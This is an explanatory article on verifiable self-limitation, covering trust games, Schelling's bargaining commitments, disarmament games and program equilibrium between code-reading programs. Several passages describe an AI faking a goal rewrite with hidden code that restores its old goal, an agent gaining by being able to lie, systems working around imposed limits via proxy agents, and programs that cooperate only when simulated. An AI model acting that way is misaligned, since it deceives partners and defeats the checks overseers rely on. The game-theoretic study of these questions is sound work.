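# Verifiable self-limitation as a way for AI systems to earn trust or cooperation

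## How having fewer options can make an agent better off

Verifiable self-limitation is a way for an agent to gain trust by accepting a limit that others can check. An agent is a person, firm, state or computer program that picks actions to get what it prefers. A limit is the lasting absence of an action, ability or resource that the agent could otherwise have used. A partner, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system, checks the limit and then decides how much trust, access or cooperation to give the agent. For example, a bank might let an AI system handle customer accounts only after confirming that the system has no means of moving money out of them.

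People have long limited their own options to earn trust. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that enemies in the ancient world handed over hostages and married their children to one another. Writers on advanced AI had taken up the idea by 2008. It seems to conflict with a simple argument, accepted by many of the same writers, that an agent should never want fewer options.

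### Why a lone agent keeps its options

Suppose an agent chooses from a set of actions S, and someone enlarges the set to L, which contains everything in S and more. If u(a) is the value of action a to the agent, then the maximum of u over L is at least as high as the maximum of u over S, because the best action in S is still there to take. A new option that is worse than the old favourite changes nothing, since the agent can ignore it. Extra options may be useless, but they never hurt. (A reasoner with little computing time can lose by having more to evaluate, but that is a cost of thinking, and the argument sets it aside.)

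In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe of separate regions, where resources unlock actions. They reason that resources are "never detrimental" because having more of them can only add to the agent's freedom of action. They prove that an agent with no interest in a region will still extract resources from it if the extraction yields at least as many resources as it uses and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. In their toy example, the agent can burn a bit of one region for energy and use the energy to improve another. Under mild conditions, it burns every bit, or all but one, of the region it does not care about.

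In the model, each region's next state depends on its present state and the action the agent takes there, not on the actions the agent could have taken. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can handle other agents only by assuming that the agent has some general method for predicting how a region, including its inhabitants, will respond. The model would not cover inhabitants who looked at the agent's powers before deciding what to do, so its conclusion that more is never worse would not apply in that case.

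### A trust game

A small game illustrates how having fewer options can help an agent. A partner first decides whether to rely on the agent. If the partner does, the agent can honour that reliance or exploit it.

| Outcome | Partner gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| No reliance | 1 | 1 |
| Reliance honoured | 3 | 3 |
| Reliance exploited | 0 | 5 |

If the partner relies on the agent, the agent can get 5 by exploiting the partner or 3 by cooperating, so it exploits. The partner foresees this and declines, because it would get 0 if exploited and gets 1 by declining. Both end up with 1. Without the option to exploit, the agent could have had 3.

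If the partner can see that exploitation is no longer possible, it knows the agent can only honour. The partner therefore relies on the agent, because doing so yields 3 instead of 1. The agent also gets 3, which is 2 more than it got when exploitation, its most profitable move, was available.

If the agent loses the same ability without the partner knowing, the partner's calculation doesn't change and the agent still gets 1. The agent gains only because the partner believes the ability is gone. This gives the agent a reason to fake the limit, since keeping the ability while the partner believes it is gone gets the agent 5, more than it would get with a real limit. The partner therefore needs a way to verify the limit without relying on the agent's word.

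The check need not be perfect. Let q be the probability the partner assigns to the limit being real, and assume that an agent without the limit will certainly exploit the partner. Relying on the agent then gives the partner 3 if the limit is real and 0 otherwise, an average of 3q. Staying out gives a certain 1, so the partner relies on the agent when q is at least one third. This threshold is low because exploitation leaves the partner only 1 worse off than staying out. If exploitation left the partner with −9 instead of 0, the condition would become 3q − 9(1 − q) ≥ 1, and q would have to be at least five sixths.

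These payoffs were chosen so that the limit helps, and in many games it would not. A limit can help its owner only where both sides have something to gain. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) observes that a restriction can never benefit the player under it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or in a game where all players receive identical rewards. The reasoning for zero-sum games is close to the lone-agent argument. A player can expect the best result it can guarantee against a hostile opponent, and having fewer strategies cannot raise that guarantee. In the paper's example, one side distributes four regiments over two battlefields and the other distributes three. When the stronger side had to place two of its four regiments at random, the weaker side's expected payoff rose from −14/9 to 0, and the stronger side's fell by the same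 amount.

The forum post *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help* gives a rough estimate of how common such games are. It generates small two-player games with random payoffs, computes their equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone), deletes one option from one player and computes them again. Usually, the deletion raised that player's average payoff less than a third of the time, while it raised the other player's about half the time. A commenter rightly objected that these numbers depend heavily on which games are drawn, and random deletion is also a poor stand-in for an agent choosing which option to give up. Still, the asymmetry suggests that a partner will often have reason to want a limit that the agent has no reason to accept.

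### Schelling on binding oneself

The classic statement of this idea is in Schelling's (1956) *An Essay on Bargaining*, reprinted as the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which says that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main illustration is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows both figures, so he won't believe the buyer who says he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him more than $1,000 worse off than walking away, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

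Schelling pointed out that the seller can undo the buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The bet works only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or has no interest in dealing. Other devices move the decision further from the negotiator's control. A board that cannot meet again for months may authorize a buyer's agent to spend no more than $16,000. American negotiators can hold a position firmly when a statute fixes it and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to amend it. Union officials who stir up their members before wage talks give up some of their power to settle, and management then faces a strike that the officials could not call off.

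In a footnote he lists plainer cases. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and banks fit time locks to their vaults. Nobody gains by threatening a driver or clerk who cannot open the door.

In the house sale the buyer's gain is the seller's loss. Schelling's section on promises is closer to the trust game, because there both sides want the commitment to exist. He points out that textbooks list among the privileges of corporations the right to be sued, an odd thing to want until one sees that nobody would lend to a company without it. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, yet neither can find a way to make the oath binding. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to ruin the island. One of the small games that close the essay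 has nearly the structure of the trust game: both players prefer mutual restraint, each is tempted to cheat, and if they move in turn it is enough that one of them can commit to abstaining, since the other can then safely go first. (If they move at the same moment, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both must be able to bind themselves.)

He says a commitment is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it, as in the trust game with the unseen limit. He also found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Most of their methods are ambiguous or only sometimes available. Much of the interest in commitments by AI systems comes from the hope that software might do better.

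### Changing goals to make deals possible

The hope that an AI could earn trust by verifiably limiting itself appears early in the literature on advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with almost any final goal (a goal they value for its own sake) will try to keep that goal from being changed, because a future self with different goals would work for different ends. But he also listed situations in which an agent might change its goals on purpose, including one he called social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to keep its side. It might therefore adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it has done so.

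*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, describes an earlier version, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. The agent adds a desire for retribution to its goals, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and reveals this to an opponent as a deterrent. The mechanism for making the commitment believable is the same, but Omohundro's agent uses it to threaten, while Bostrom's uses it to reassure.

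*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why an agent might serve its old goal better by adopting a new one than by only acting as though it had. Others respond to the agent's goal as well as to its behaviour. In the paper's example, an AI promises a woman named Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward no longer serves the AI. Alice knows this, so she is mean. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking its word would be painful to it, she can expect the reward and has a reason to be nice.

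Reputation might serve the same purpose, and Miller and colleagues grant that in repeated dealings it sometimes will. But an agent that can rewrite its goals, they argue, can betray someone today and regain trust tomorrow by publicly rewriting them. It therefore has less to lose from a bad reputation, and partners should put less weight on a good one. Miller and colleagues also note that the agent has a reason to fake a rewrite, because it best achieves its original goal if others wrongly believe that goal has changed. It might, for example, hide code that later restores the original goal. Partners who understand this will look for evidence that is hard to forge.

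An agent can also be worse off when others know it cannot lie. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who cannot tell only raids the fields. If the defender can lie, the attacker ignores its claims and always raids. If the attacker knows that the defender cannot lie, the defender will announce a strong castle, so the attacker will infer that a silent one is weak and destroy it, which happens half the time. When raids do little enough damage, the defender is better off being able to lie, even though everyone knows that it can.

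Bostrom's exception concerns an agent that changes its goals but keeps all its abilities. He also allows that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge or intelligence when it gains from this through strategic commitments or signalling. He notes that the textbook result that information never has negative value assumes other agents cannot see inside the one that holds it. He does not develop these points into an account of giving up abilities. That would be a natural extension, but a partner would then have to check the agent's abilities, which is quite different from checking its goals.

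### Promise, penalty, changed goal, inability

The trust game separates four things that ordinary speech runs together under "commitment".

A promise alone does not change the payoffs. The agent still gets 5 for exploiting its partner and 3 for honouring the promise, so a partner that knows the payoffs will still decline. Schelling's and Miller's examples both start from this failure.

A penalty leaves the agent free to exploit its partner but reduces what it gains by doing so. A fine of more than 2 lowers the payoff from exploitation from 5 to less than the 3 from cooperation. This makes the agent's promise to cooperate credible, meaning that the partner has good reason to expect the agent to keep it when breaking it would otherwise benefit the agent. The fine has to exceed the extra gain from exploitation, so if exploitation came to be worth 10, the fine would have to exceed 7. Someone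 also has to detect the breach and collect the fine, and must be unwilling to accept an offer to waive it, as the seller's approach to the third party shows.

An agent whose goal has been changed could still exploit its partner, and no outside party would punish it, but it no longer prefers to. Changing the goal can cover situations that nobody foresaw when drafting a list of fines. However, the partner now has to verify what the agent wants and that it will keep wanting it.

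True inability removes the third row of the table, so the size of the temptation and the agent's motives no longer matter. Others still have to establish that the ability is absent and that the agent cannot recover it or get the same result some other way. Omohundro warned that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve, for example by building proxy agents to do what it could not do itself. If the agent can get around an inability, the inability is only a penalty, equal to the extra effort and resources the workaround takes.

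There are three main kinds of proposal for giving AI systems limits that others can verify. The first lets a partner read the code of the program that will act and work out what it can and cannot do, including how its behaviour depends on the partner's own. In the second, developers train a particular skill or piece of knowledge out of an existing model, and the partner tests whether it is gone. The third uses a chip or the surrounding equipment to block a prohibited action whatever the model computes, and this hardware may also give the partner signed evidence of which code is running.

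For each of them, we can ask whether the partner can verify the limit well enough for what it stands to lose, and whether an agent would choose the limit. Developers can impose a limit without asking, but a system that would not have chosen it has a reason to look for the kind of workaround Omohundro describes. In the trust game, the choice is easy because the agent could never have got the payoff of 5 anyway. An agent that also expects to meet partners who do not check, or adversaries who would exploit its weakness, has to weigh the value of the lost option against the trust it gains by giving that option up.

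## Giving up actions before the game begins: results from game theory

In the trust game, only one side can exploit the other, so only that side needs to limit itself. Often both sides have something to give up, and each has to decide what to give up without knowing what it will get in return. Game theorists study this by adding a stage before the game in which players discard some of their own actions. The models in this section assume that discarding an action is permanent and visible to everyone.

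### One round of commitment

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied a two-stage model. Players first publicly commit to keep only some of their actions, then play the original game with the actions they have left and the same payoffs. No player can discard another's actions. To decide what to keep, a player works out how the second stage would go after every combination of commitments.

In this example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Any player who can still defect in the second stage will do so, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the result depends only on who has kept that option. Payoff pairs list the agent's payoff first.

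| | Partner keeps defection | Partner gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps defection | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Agent gives it up | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If only the agent gives up defection, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. If the partner has given it up, the agent gets 5 by keeping the option to defect and 3 by giving it up too. Keeping the option is better either way, so both keep it and get 1 each. The table has the same payoffs as the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so the earlier stage only makes the players face the dilemma sooner.

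The result is better when the same two players meet a fixed, known number of times. Renou shows that the power to commit can then lead to an efficient result, although cooperation in such games normally unravels from the last round backwards. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for all the rounds, so a player can rule out defecting first and still be able to retaliate.

One-sided limits do work in the stag hunt. Two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, and a hunter who doesn't trust the other to hunt the stag will choose the hare. If one hunter visibly leaves the hare snares at home, the other can expect 5 from the stag and only 3 from a hare, and so joins the stag hunt.

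A one-sided limit benefits an agent when losing the option changes what its partner does, and the partner's new choice is worth more to the agent than the option was. Both conditions hold in the trust game and the stag hunt, where the partner holds back only because of what the agent might do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner defects whether or not the agent can defect, so the limit doesn't change the partner's choice. Before giving up an option, an agent should therefore consider what its partner would do if certain of the agent's cooperation.

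In the stag hunt, the hunters may not even need to use their power to commit. In Renou's model, both could still lock themselves into hunting hares, since neither gains by being the only one to do otherwise. Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, add a small cost for each commitment, let players give up the right to commit later, and continue the process until nobody wants to restrict themselves further. Locking in hares together is then no longer stable, because once one hunter has done it, the other would save the cost by staying free. Dutta and Ishii prove that in the stag hunt and in pure coordination games, the only possible outcome is the efficient one, provided players don't randomise while committing. Players can reach it without giving up any actions, because a hunter who could have forced the stag hunt but chose not to must already expect it. They don't claim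 that this holds for games in general.

All these players can also choose to give up nothing. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that a player without that option can end up worse off than with no commitment stage. In one example, a leading firm must commit to one of two ranges of output before it competes with a rival. With no commitment stage, it would produce 5/11 and earn about 0.12. One range runs from 1/8 to 1/3, and the other holds all remaining quantities, including 5/11. But the second range also supports an equilibrium in which the rival expects the leader to produce only 1/8, and gains so much from this that 1/8 becomes the leader's best available response. To avoid that outcome, the leader picks the first range, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08. If it could decline to commit, it would be sure of at least the lowest payoff it could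 get without commitment.

### Restrictions on both sides

*Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009) characterises every outcome that two players can reach by restricting their own actions before the game. The 2006 working paper of the same title sets out the reasoning for games in which each player chooses a number on a scale, such as a tax rate, and each player's payoff has a single peak as that player's own number varies. Each player first commits to an interval of the scale and later picks a point inside it.

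Bade and colleagues prove that, for any given outcome, only four of the infinitely many pairs of intervals need to be checked. In each of these pairs, one player, the leader, keeps a single action. The other, the follower, keeps its best reply to that action, plus either everything above that reply or everything below it. If any pair of intervals leads to the outcome, so does a pair of this kind. Such a pair is stable if the leader, knowing how the restricted follower would respond, would not prefer to have fixed a different action.

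It follows that at least one player must be giving its unrestricted best reply. If limits kept both players from their preferred actions, either could move its own limit slightly towards the action it preferred. The other would stay at its own limit, so the player that moved would gain. This rules out mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation, because neither cooperator is giving its best reply. Bade and colleagues find that a fixed number of rounds of gradual commitment reaches exactly the same outcomes as one round.

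Their tax example shows how mutual restriction can benefit both sides. Two countries tax capital that moves freely between them. Each gains by undercutting the other, so both end up with lower rates than they would like. If one country binds itself by treaty to a higher rate, the other's best reply is to raise its rate too, but to stay slightly lower to attract capital. Both do better than in the original game's only equilibrium.

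Yet both countries could do better. The follower is at the peak of its own payoff, so raising its rate slightly would barely lower that payoff and would clearly help the leader. The leader could compensate it by raising its own rate slightly. But no pair of limits will keep the follower at the higher rate, since whichever country is left free to adjust will choose its best reply. The working paper proves that this inefficiency is general in games with smooth payoffs. Outside exceptional cases, for any reachable outcome away from the ends of the scale, some other pair of actions would make one player better off and neither worse off. A reachable outcome can still beat every equilibrium of the original game because those equilibria were even less efficient.

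In the tax game, a commitment by one country would have been enough, but Bade and colleagues also construct a game in which it would not be. Its only equilibrium pays player 1 about 1.33 and player 2 about −19.5. A commitment by one player alone would leave the other worse off, with player 1 getting 0 if player 2 committed and player 2 getting about −26.7 if player 1 did. If player 1 instead rules out all its actions below 8/9, player 2 can no longer push player 1's payoff down to 0, and the best action for player 2 to commit to becomes 1/9. The payoffs are then about 1.78 and −17.8, better for both than the original equilibrium. Player 1 would have answered 1/9 with 8/9 anyway, so the limit doesn't keep it from playing its best reply. The limit helps because it removes player 2's reason to commit to a harsher action. Such cases seem rather special. When each player's payoff only rises or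 only falls as the other's action increases, they require at least one player whose best reply rises over part of the range of the other's actions and falls over another part.

### Disarming in turns

In Deng and Conitzer's *Disarmament Games* (2017), two players take turns either discarding some of their actions or ending the process, and then play the game with the actions they have left. The opening example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, Painful, which is bad for both players. The row player's payoff is listed first.

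| | Column plays Cooperate | Column plays Defect | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row plays Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by choosing Defect whatever the other does, so without disarmament both get 1. Suppose Row discards Defect. If the process stopped there, Column would defect and Row would choose Painful, giving both 0.5, because cooperating would give Row 0. Column can do better by discarding Defect too. With only Cooperate and Painful left, each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and both get 3. Row can foresee this, so it is willing to discard Defect first.

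The action Painful makes it safe for Row to disarm first. After Row gives up the action that tempted it, it can still use Painful to make defection unrewarding, and it would want to do so. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player to disarm has no such protection, so disarmament never begins.

A player's security level is the payoff it could guarantee itself by stopping now. Deng and Conitzer show that a longer sequence can be part of an equilibrium exactly when, at every turn, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than the payoff that player will get if everyone carries on to the end. This makes a proposed sequence easy to check, but finding one is much harder. When players can only discard whole actions, deciding whether disarmament can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, even with a limit of three rounds. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly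 in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Small games remain manageable because a computer can try all the sequences.

The result changes if players can give up part of an action by capping the probability with which they take it. Deng and Conitzer suggest making an action unavailable on cloudy days, or treating the probability as the share of a player's resources that goes to a course of action. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row can start by capping its chance of defecting at one half. If Column then defects without lowering its own cap, it gets 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 3, which is the same as it would get from full cooperation. So Column can lower its own cap instead, but not below 2/7, or Row would gain by stopping. As the players continue in this way, both caps shrink towards zero.

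The remaining problem is that a player who knows its next cut is the last has no reason to make it, so the other player has no reason to make the cut before that, and so on back to the start. For the same reason, playing a fixed number of rounds doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation. Deng and Conitzer's solution is to end the process with some small probability after each step, so that neither player knows which cut will be the last. As that probability goes to zero, each player's expected payoff approaches 3.

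They prove a folk theorem for this kind of disarmament in two-player games. If some choice of strategies in the original game, including randomised ones, gives each player a payoff strictly above their initial security level, then the disarmament game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least that payoff. Achieving this exactly may take infinitely many rounds, but a finite number comes close, and that number grows in proportion to the precision required.

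The payoffs from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet this condition, since 3 is above the security level of 1. The theorem guarantees both players at least 3, but not that they will get it by cooperating. In another of Deng and Conitzer's examples, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 12. With both caps at one half, the players average 4 each, so neither would disarm further to reach full cooperation, which is worth only 3. Extending their calculation, with the other payoffs kept at 3, 1 and 0, shows that disarmament can lead all the way to mutual cooperation as long as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is below 6, twice the reward for cooperating, as it is when that payoff is 5.

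### Giving up resources

In practice it is hard to discard a single strategy. A country can scrap a missile, for example, but not just one of the plans for using it. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, therefore let players give up resources. Giving up a resource removes every strategy that uses it.

In their first example, both players have resources x and y. Using x gives the user 1 and costs the opponent 2. Using y gives the user nothing and also costs the opponent 2. In the best equilibrium without disarmament both use only x and end up with −1. They can get to 0 in three steps:

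1. Player 0 gives up x and keeps y.
2. Player 1 gives up both x and y. If it stopped and used x instead, player 0 could respond with y, and player 1 would get at most −1.
3. Player 0 gives up y, which it has no further use for.

If player 0 had given up both actions at once, player 1 would have kept x, gained 1 and left player 0 with −2. The order matters because y is only a deterrent, and the player who goes first has to keep it until the other has given up x.

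This is closer to how an AI system would lose an ability. A developer can cut off network access or try to train out a skill, but can't delete only the plan to rob one particular partner. Every plan that depends on the lost access or skill goes too, including harmless and useful ones. The agent may also lose a means of protecting itself, as player 0 would have if it had given up y at the start.

Deng and Conitzer also address a weakness of the earlier paper, where an equilibrium may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. If players only believe threats the other side would be willing to carry out, a resource that harms its own user no longer deters anyone. In the example, y still works as a threat, since player 0 loses nothing by using it. Deciding whether a given outcome can be reached remains NP-complete under either standard when players must give up resources whole. If they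 can give them up in fractions, a folk theorem holds again, this time for any number of players, with the added restriction that the outcome can't require anyone to use a resource that hurts them. An agent could give up computing power bit by bit in this way, but it is harder to see how it would give up part of a skill.

The model assumes that the effects of different resources add up, whereas an AI's abilities are often dangerous in combination. Deng and Conitzer leave combined effects to future work, along with players who can re-arm or can't fully see what the others have given up. They also point out that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. They find it reasonable to expect that players who can identify a better equilibrium will use it, but their theorems don't prove this.

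### Disarmament that helps however the game is played

If a game has several equilibria, a player may be unable to tell whether giving up an action will help, because it can't predict which equilibrium will follow. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for disarmaments that avoid this problem. They use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, and may leave someone better off. To show that a change meets this standard, they assume two things about play. First, players never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and removing such an action doesn't affect how they play. Second, players play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

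A simplified version of a game from their proofs illustrates this. An agent and a partner must settle on one of two standards, A, which the agent prefers, or B, which the partner prefers. The agent can also take advantage of the partner, and would always do so if the partner were off guard, so the partner takes precautions. If the agent visibly gives up that ability, the partner can drop them, and every outcome becomes worth 1 more to each player. The agent's payoff comes first.

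| | Agent keeps the ability | Agent gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Both choose B | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| They fail to agree | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

They still disagree about the standard, and nobody can predict the outcome. But whether they would have settled on A, settled on B or failed to agree before, they will do the same now, and both will gain.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent and its partner play the two games alike. If giving up the ability made the agent look weak, the partner might hold out for B more than before. The two could then fail to agree, leaving an agent that would have got 4 with the ability with only 2, so the improvement would no longer be safe. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the assumption is unnecessary when every outcome that might follow disarmament is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that might have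 occurred without it. That condition is much stronger, and this game doesn't meet it.

These results concern commitments that others can check by watching the game and that courts or damage to reputation might enforce. A player bound in this way can still take the action it gave up, but faces a penalty for doing so. The same calculations apply to a player that can no longer take the action, but its partner would need to verify this before play begins.

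Such improvements can be hard to recognise even when the payoffs are fully known. Checking whether a particular disarmament is safe is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is to decide whether two networks are identical when the labels on their points are ignored. Computer scientists generally think this problem lies between the easy ones and the NP-complete ones in difficulty. The result holds even in two-player games where only one player gives up a single action. Deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even when only one player may disarm. If there is a fixed limit on how many actions the players may give up, the search is no harder than the check, because there are few enough combinations to try them all.

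## Programs that read each other's code and cooperate on conditions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's payoff drops from 1 to 0 if it alone gives up defection. The agent can avoid this loss with a conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes its action depend on what the other party does or has bound itself to do. Suppose the agent binds itself to cooperate if the partner has made the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. The partner can then get 3 by matching the commitment and at most 1 by refusing. If it refuses, the agent defects and still gets at least 1, so the agent loses nothing by making the offer.

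Two conditional rules may not settle what happens. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people deciding whether to go on holiday. If each will go only if the other goes, then both going and both staying at home fit their rules. If one wants company and the other wants to get away from the first, no outcome fits. Bastianello and Ismail add a rule that in such cases the players take the fitting outcome that is best for everyone, if there is one, and otherwise all get the worst payoff in the game. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then an equilibrium, but this depends heavily on the threat of the worst payoff. With four or more players, that threat can make any outcome an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone only triggers the disagreement that gives everyone the worst payoff.

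Computer programs don't need the extra rule, because a program can make its action depend on the text of the other program, which is already fixed. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, developed the idea into a general theory. He starts from the fact that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

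### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the partner's source code with its own. If the two texts are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Suppose the partner submits this program. The agent then has these choices:

| Agent submits | Partner's program | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 3 |
| A different program that defects | Defects | 1 |
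| A different program that cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| A different program that randomises | Defects | Between 0 and 1 |

The agent does best by submitting the same program. The partner faces the same choice, so submitting two copies is an equilibrium in which both players get 3, even if the players will never meet again. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since no program gets more than 1 against a program that always defects, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

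The arrangement also breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, is enough to break it. The original and the altered program follow the same rule, but each finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect, which lowers each player's payoff by 2. Two companies would have to agree in advance on identical code, down to the last space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, expect problems as soon as someone from a different community writes a slightly different version. Each player cares about how the other program will act, and a program can find that out in two main ways.

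### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its partner's program will cooperate with it, instead of comparing the two programs' texts. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues assume unlimited computing time, while Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that stops after checking every possible proof up to a set length.

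No partner can exploit this program. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the partner will cooperate, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the partner does cooperate. If the search fails, whether because the partner defects or because the partner's code is too complex to analyse, the program defects and gets a payoff of at least 1.

Two copies of the program will also cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This is much less obvious, because the first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first will, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what would happen, and about 95% guessed that the search would reach the limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

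The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if it had a proof. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can see that if a short enough proof of this exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. So the theorem applies, and the proof exists. The argument behind it has four steps:

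1. Logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then it is possible to prove both S and the fact that S has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs cooperate when they find such a proof. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly the content of S, so steps 2 and 3 have proved S.
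4. Since S now has a proof, both programs cooperate. Written out in full, this argument is the proof that they were looking for.

The self-referring sentence keeps the programs from reasoning about each other in an endless chain. But the argument doesn't guarantee cooperation from every partner. If the partner's program always defects, finding a proof would not change its action, so step 3 fails.

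Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other. A proof of defection would make both copies defect, and by the same theorem, this means that they find such a proof. The program is also easy to exploit if its search is too short. If it checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because proving even that simple fact takes more than ten characters. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open their inner workings to each other should first switch from cooperating by default to cooperating on evidence.

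The paper also examines a program that proves something weaker, that if it cooperates, its partner will too. It is like a holidaymaker who will go only if the other goes. With long enough searches, two such programs cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever, and they also cooperate with the original proof-based program.

Unlike the copy program, proof-based programs can therefore cooperate with many differently written partners, provided the partner's cooperation is easy enough to verify. This gives other designers a reason to write clear code. One drawback is that proof-based programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when they could have earned 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot runs a second proof search that lets it defect against such partners, but Critch and colleagues leave open whether a version with limited computing time exists.

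Finding the proofs may be impractical. Trying every string of characters in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. That helps when the designers have planned for each other. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the partner is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

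### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could instead run its partner's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this problem with a program that has a small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's action.

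When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end, after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates unconditionally. The one above it copies that move, and so on up to the real players, who therefore always cooperate. The program works much like tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move in a repeated game, except that the earlier rounds are only simulated.

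A partner that always cooperates with this program gets 3. One that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, and one that defects a tenth of the time averages about 2.9. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium as long as the chance of unconditional cooperation is no more than one third. The program loses a little against a partner that always defects, getting 0 instead of 1 one time in twenty.

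Simulation only requires running the partner's program, so it works even on code that nobody can interpret. It also treats any two programs the same if they behave alike, even if their code differs. But it works only if the simulated program can't detect the simulation. Otherwise, the program could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

With a third player, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those has two more, so the simulations multiply faster than the small chance of stopping can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines a single depth at which every branch stops. Storing repeated results instead of recomputing them keeps the average running time finite.

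Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate can try to run off with 14. The other two can reliably stop this only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If the first pirate defects three quarters of the time, the other two may see different results because they run separate simulations. One may then hire a lawyer while the other doesn't, and one lawyer isn't enough. However the two respond to what they see, the first pirate averages more than 10, so it has a reason to defect.

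### How many outcomes conditional commitments can sustain

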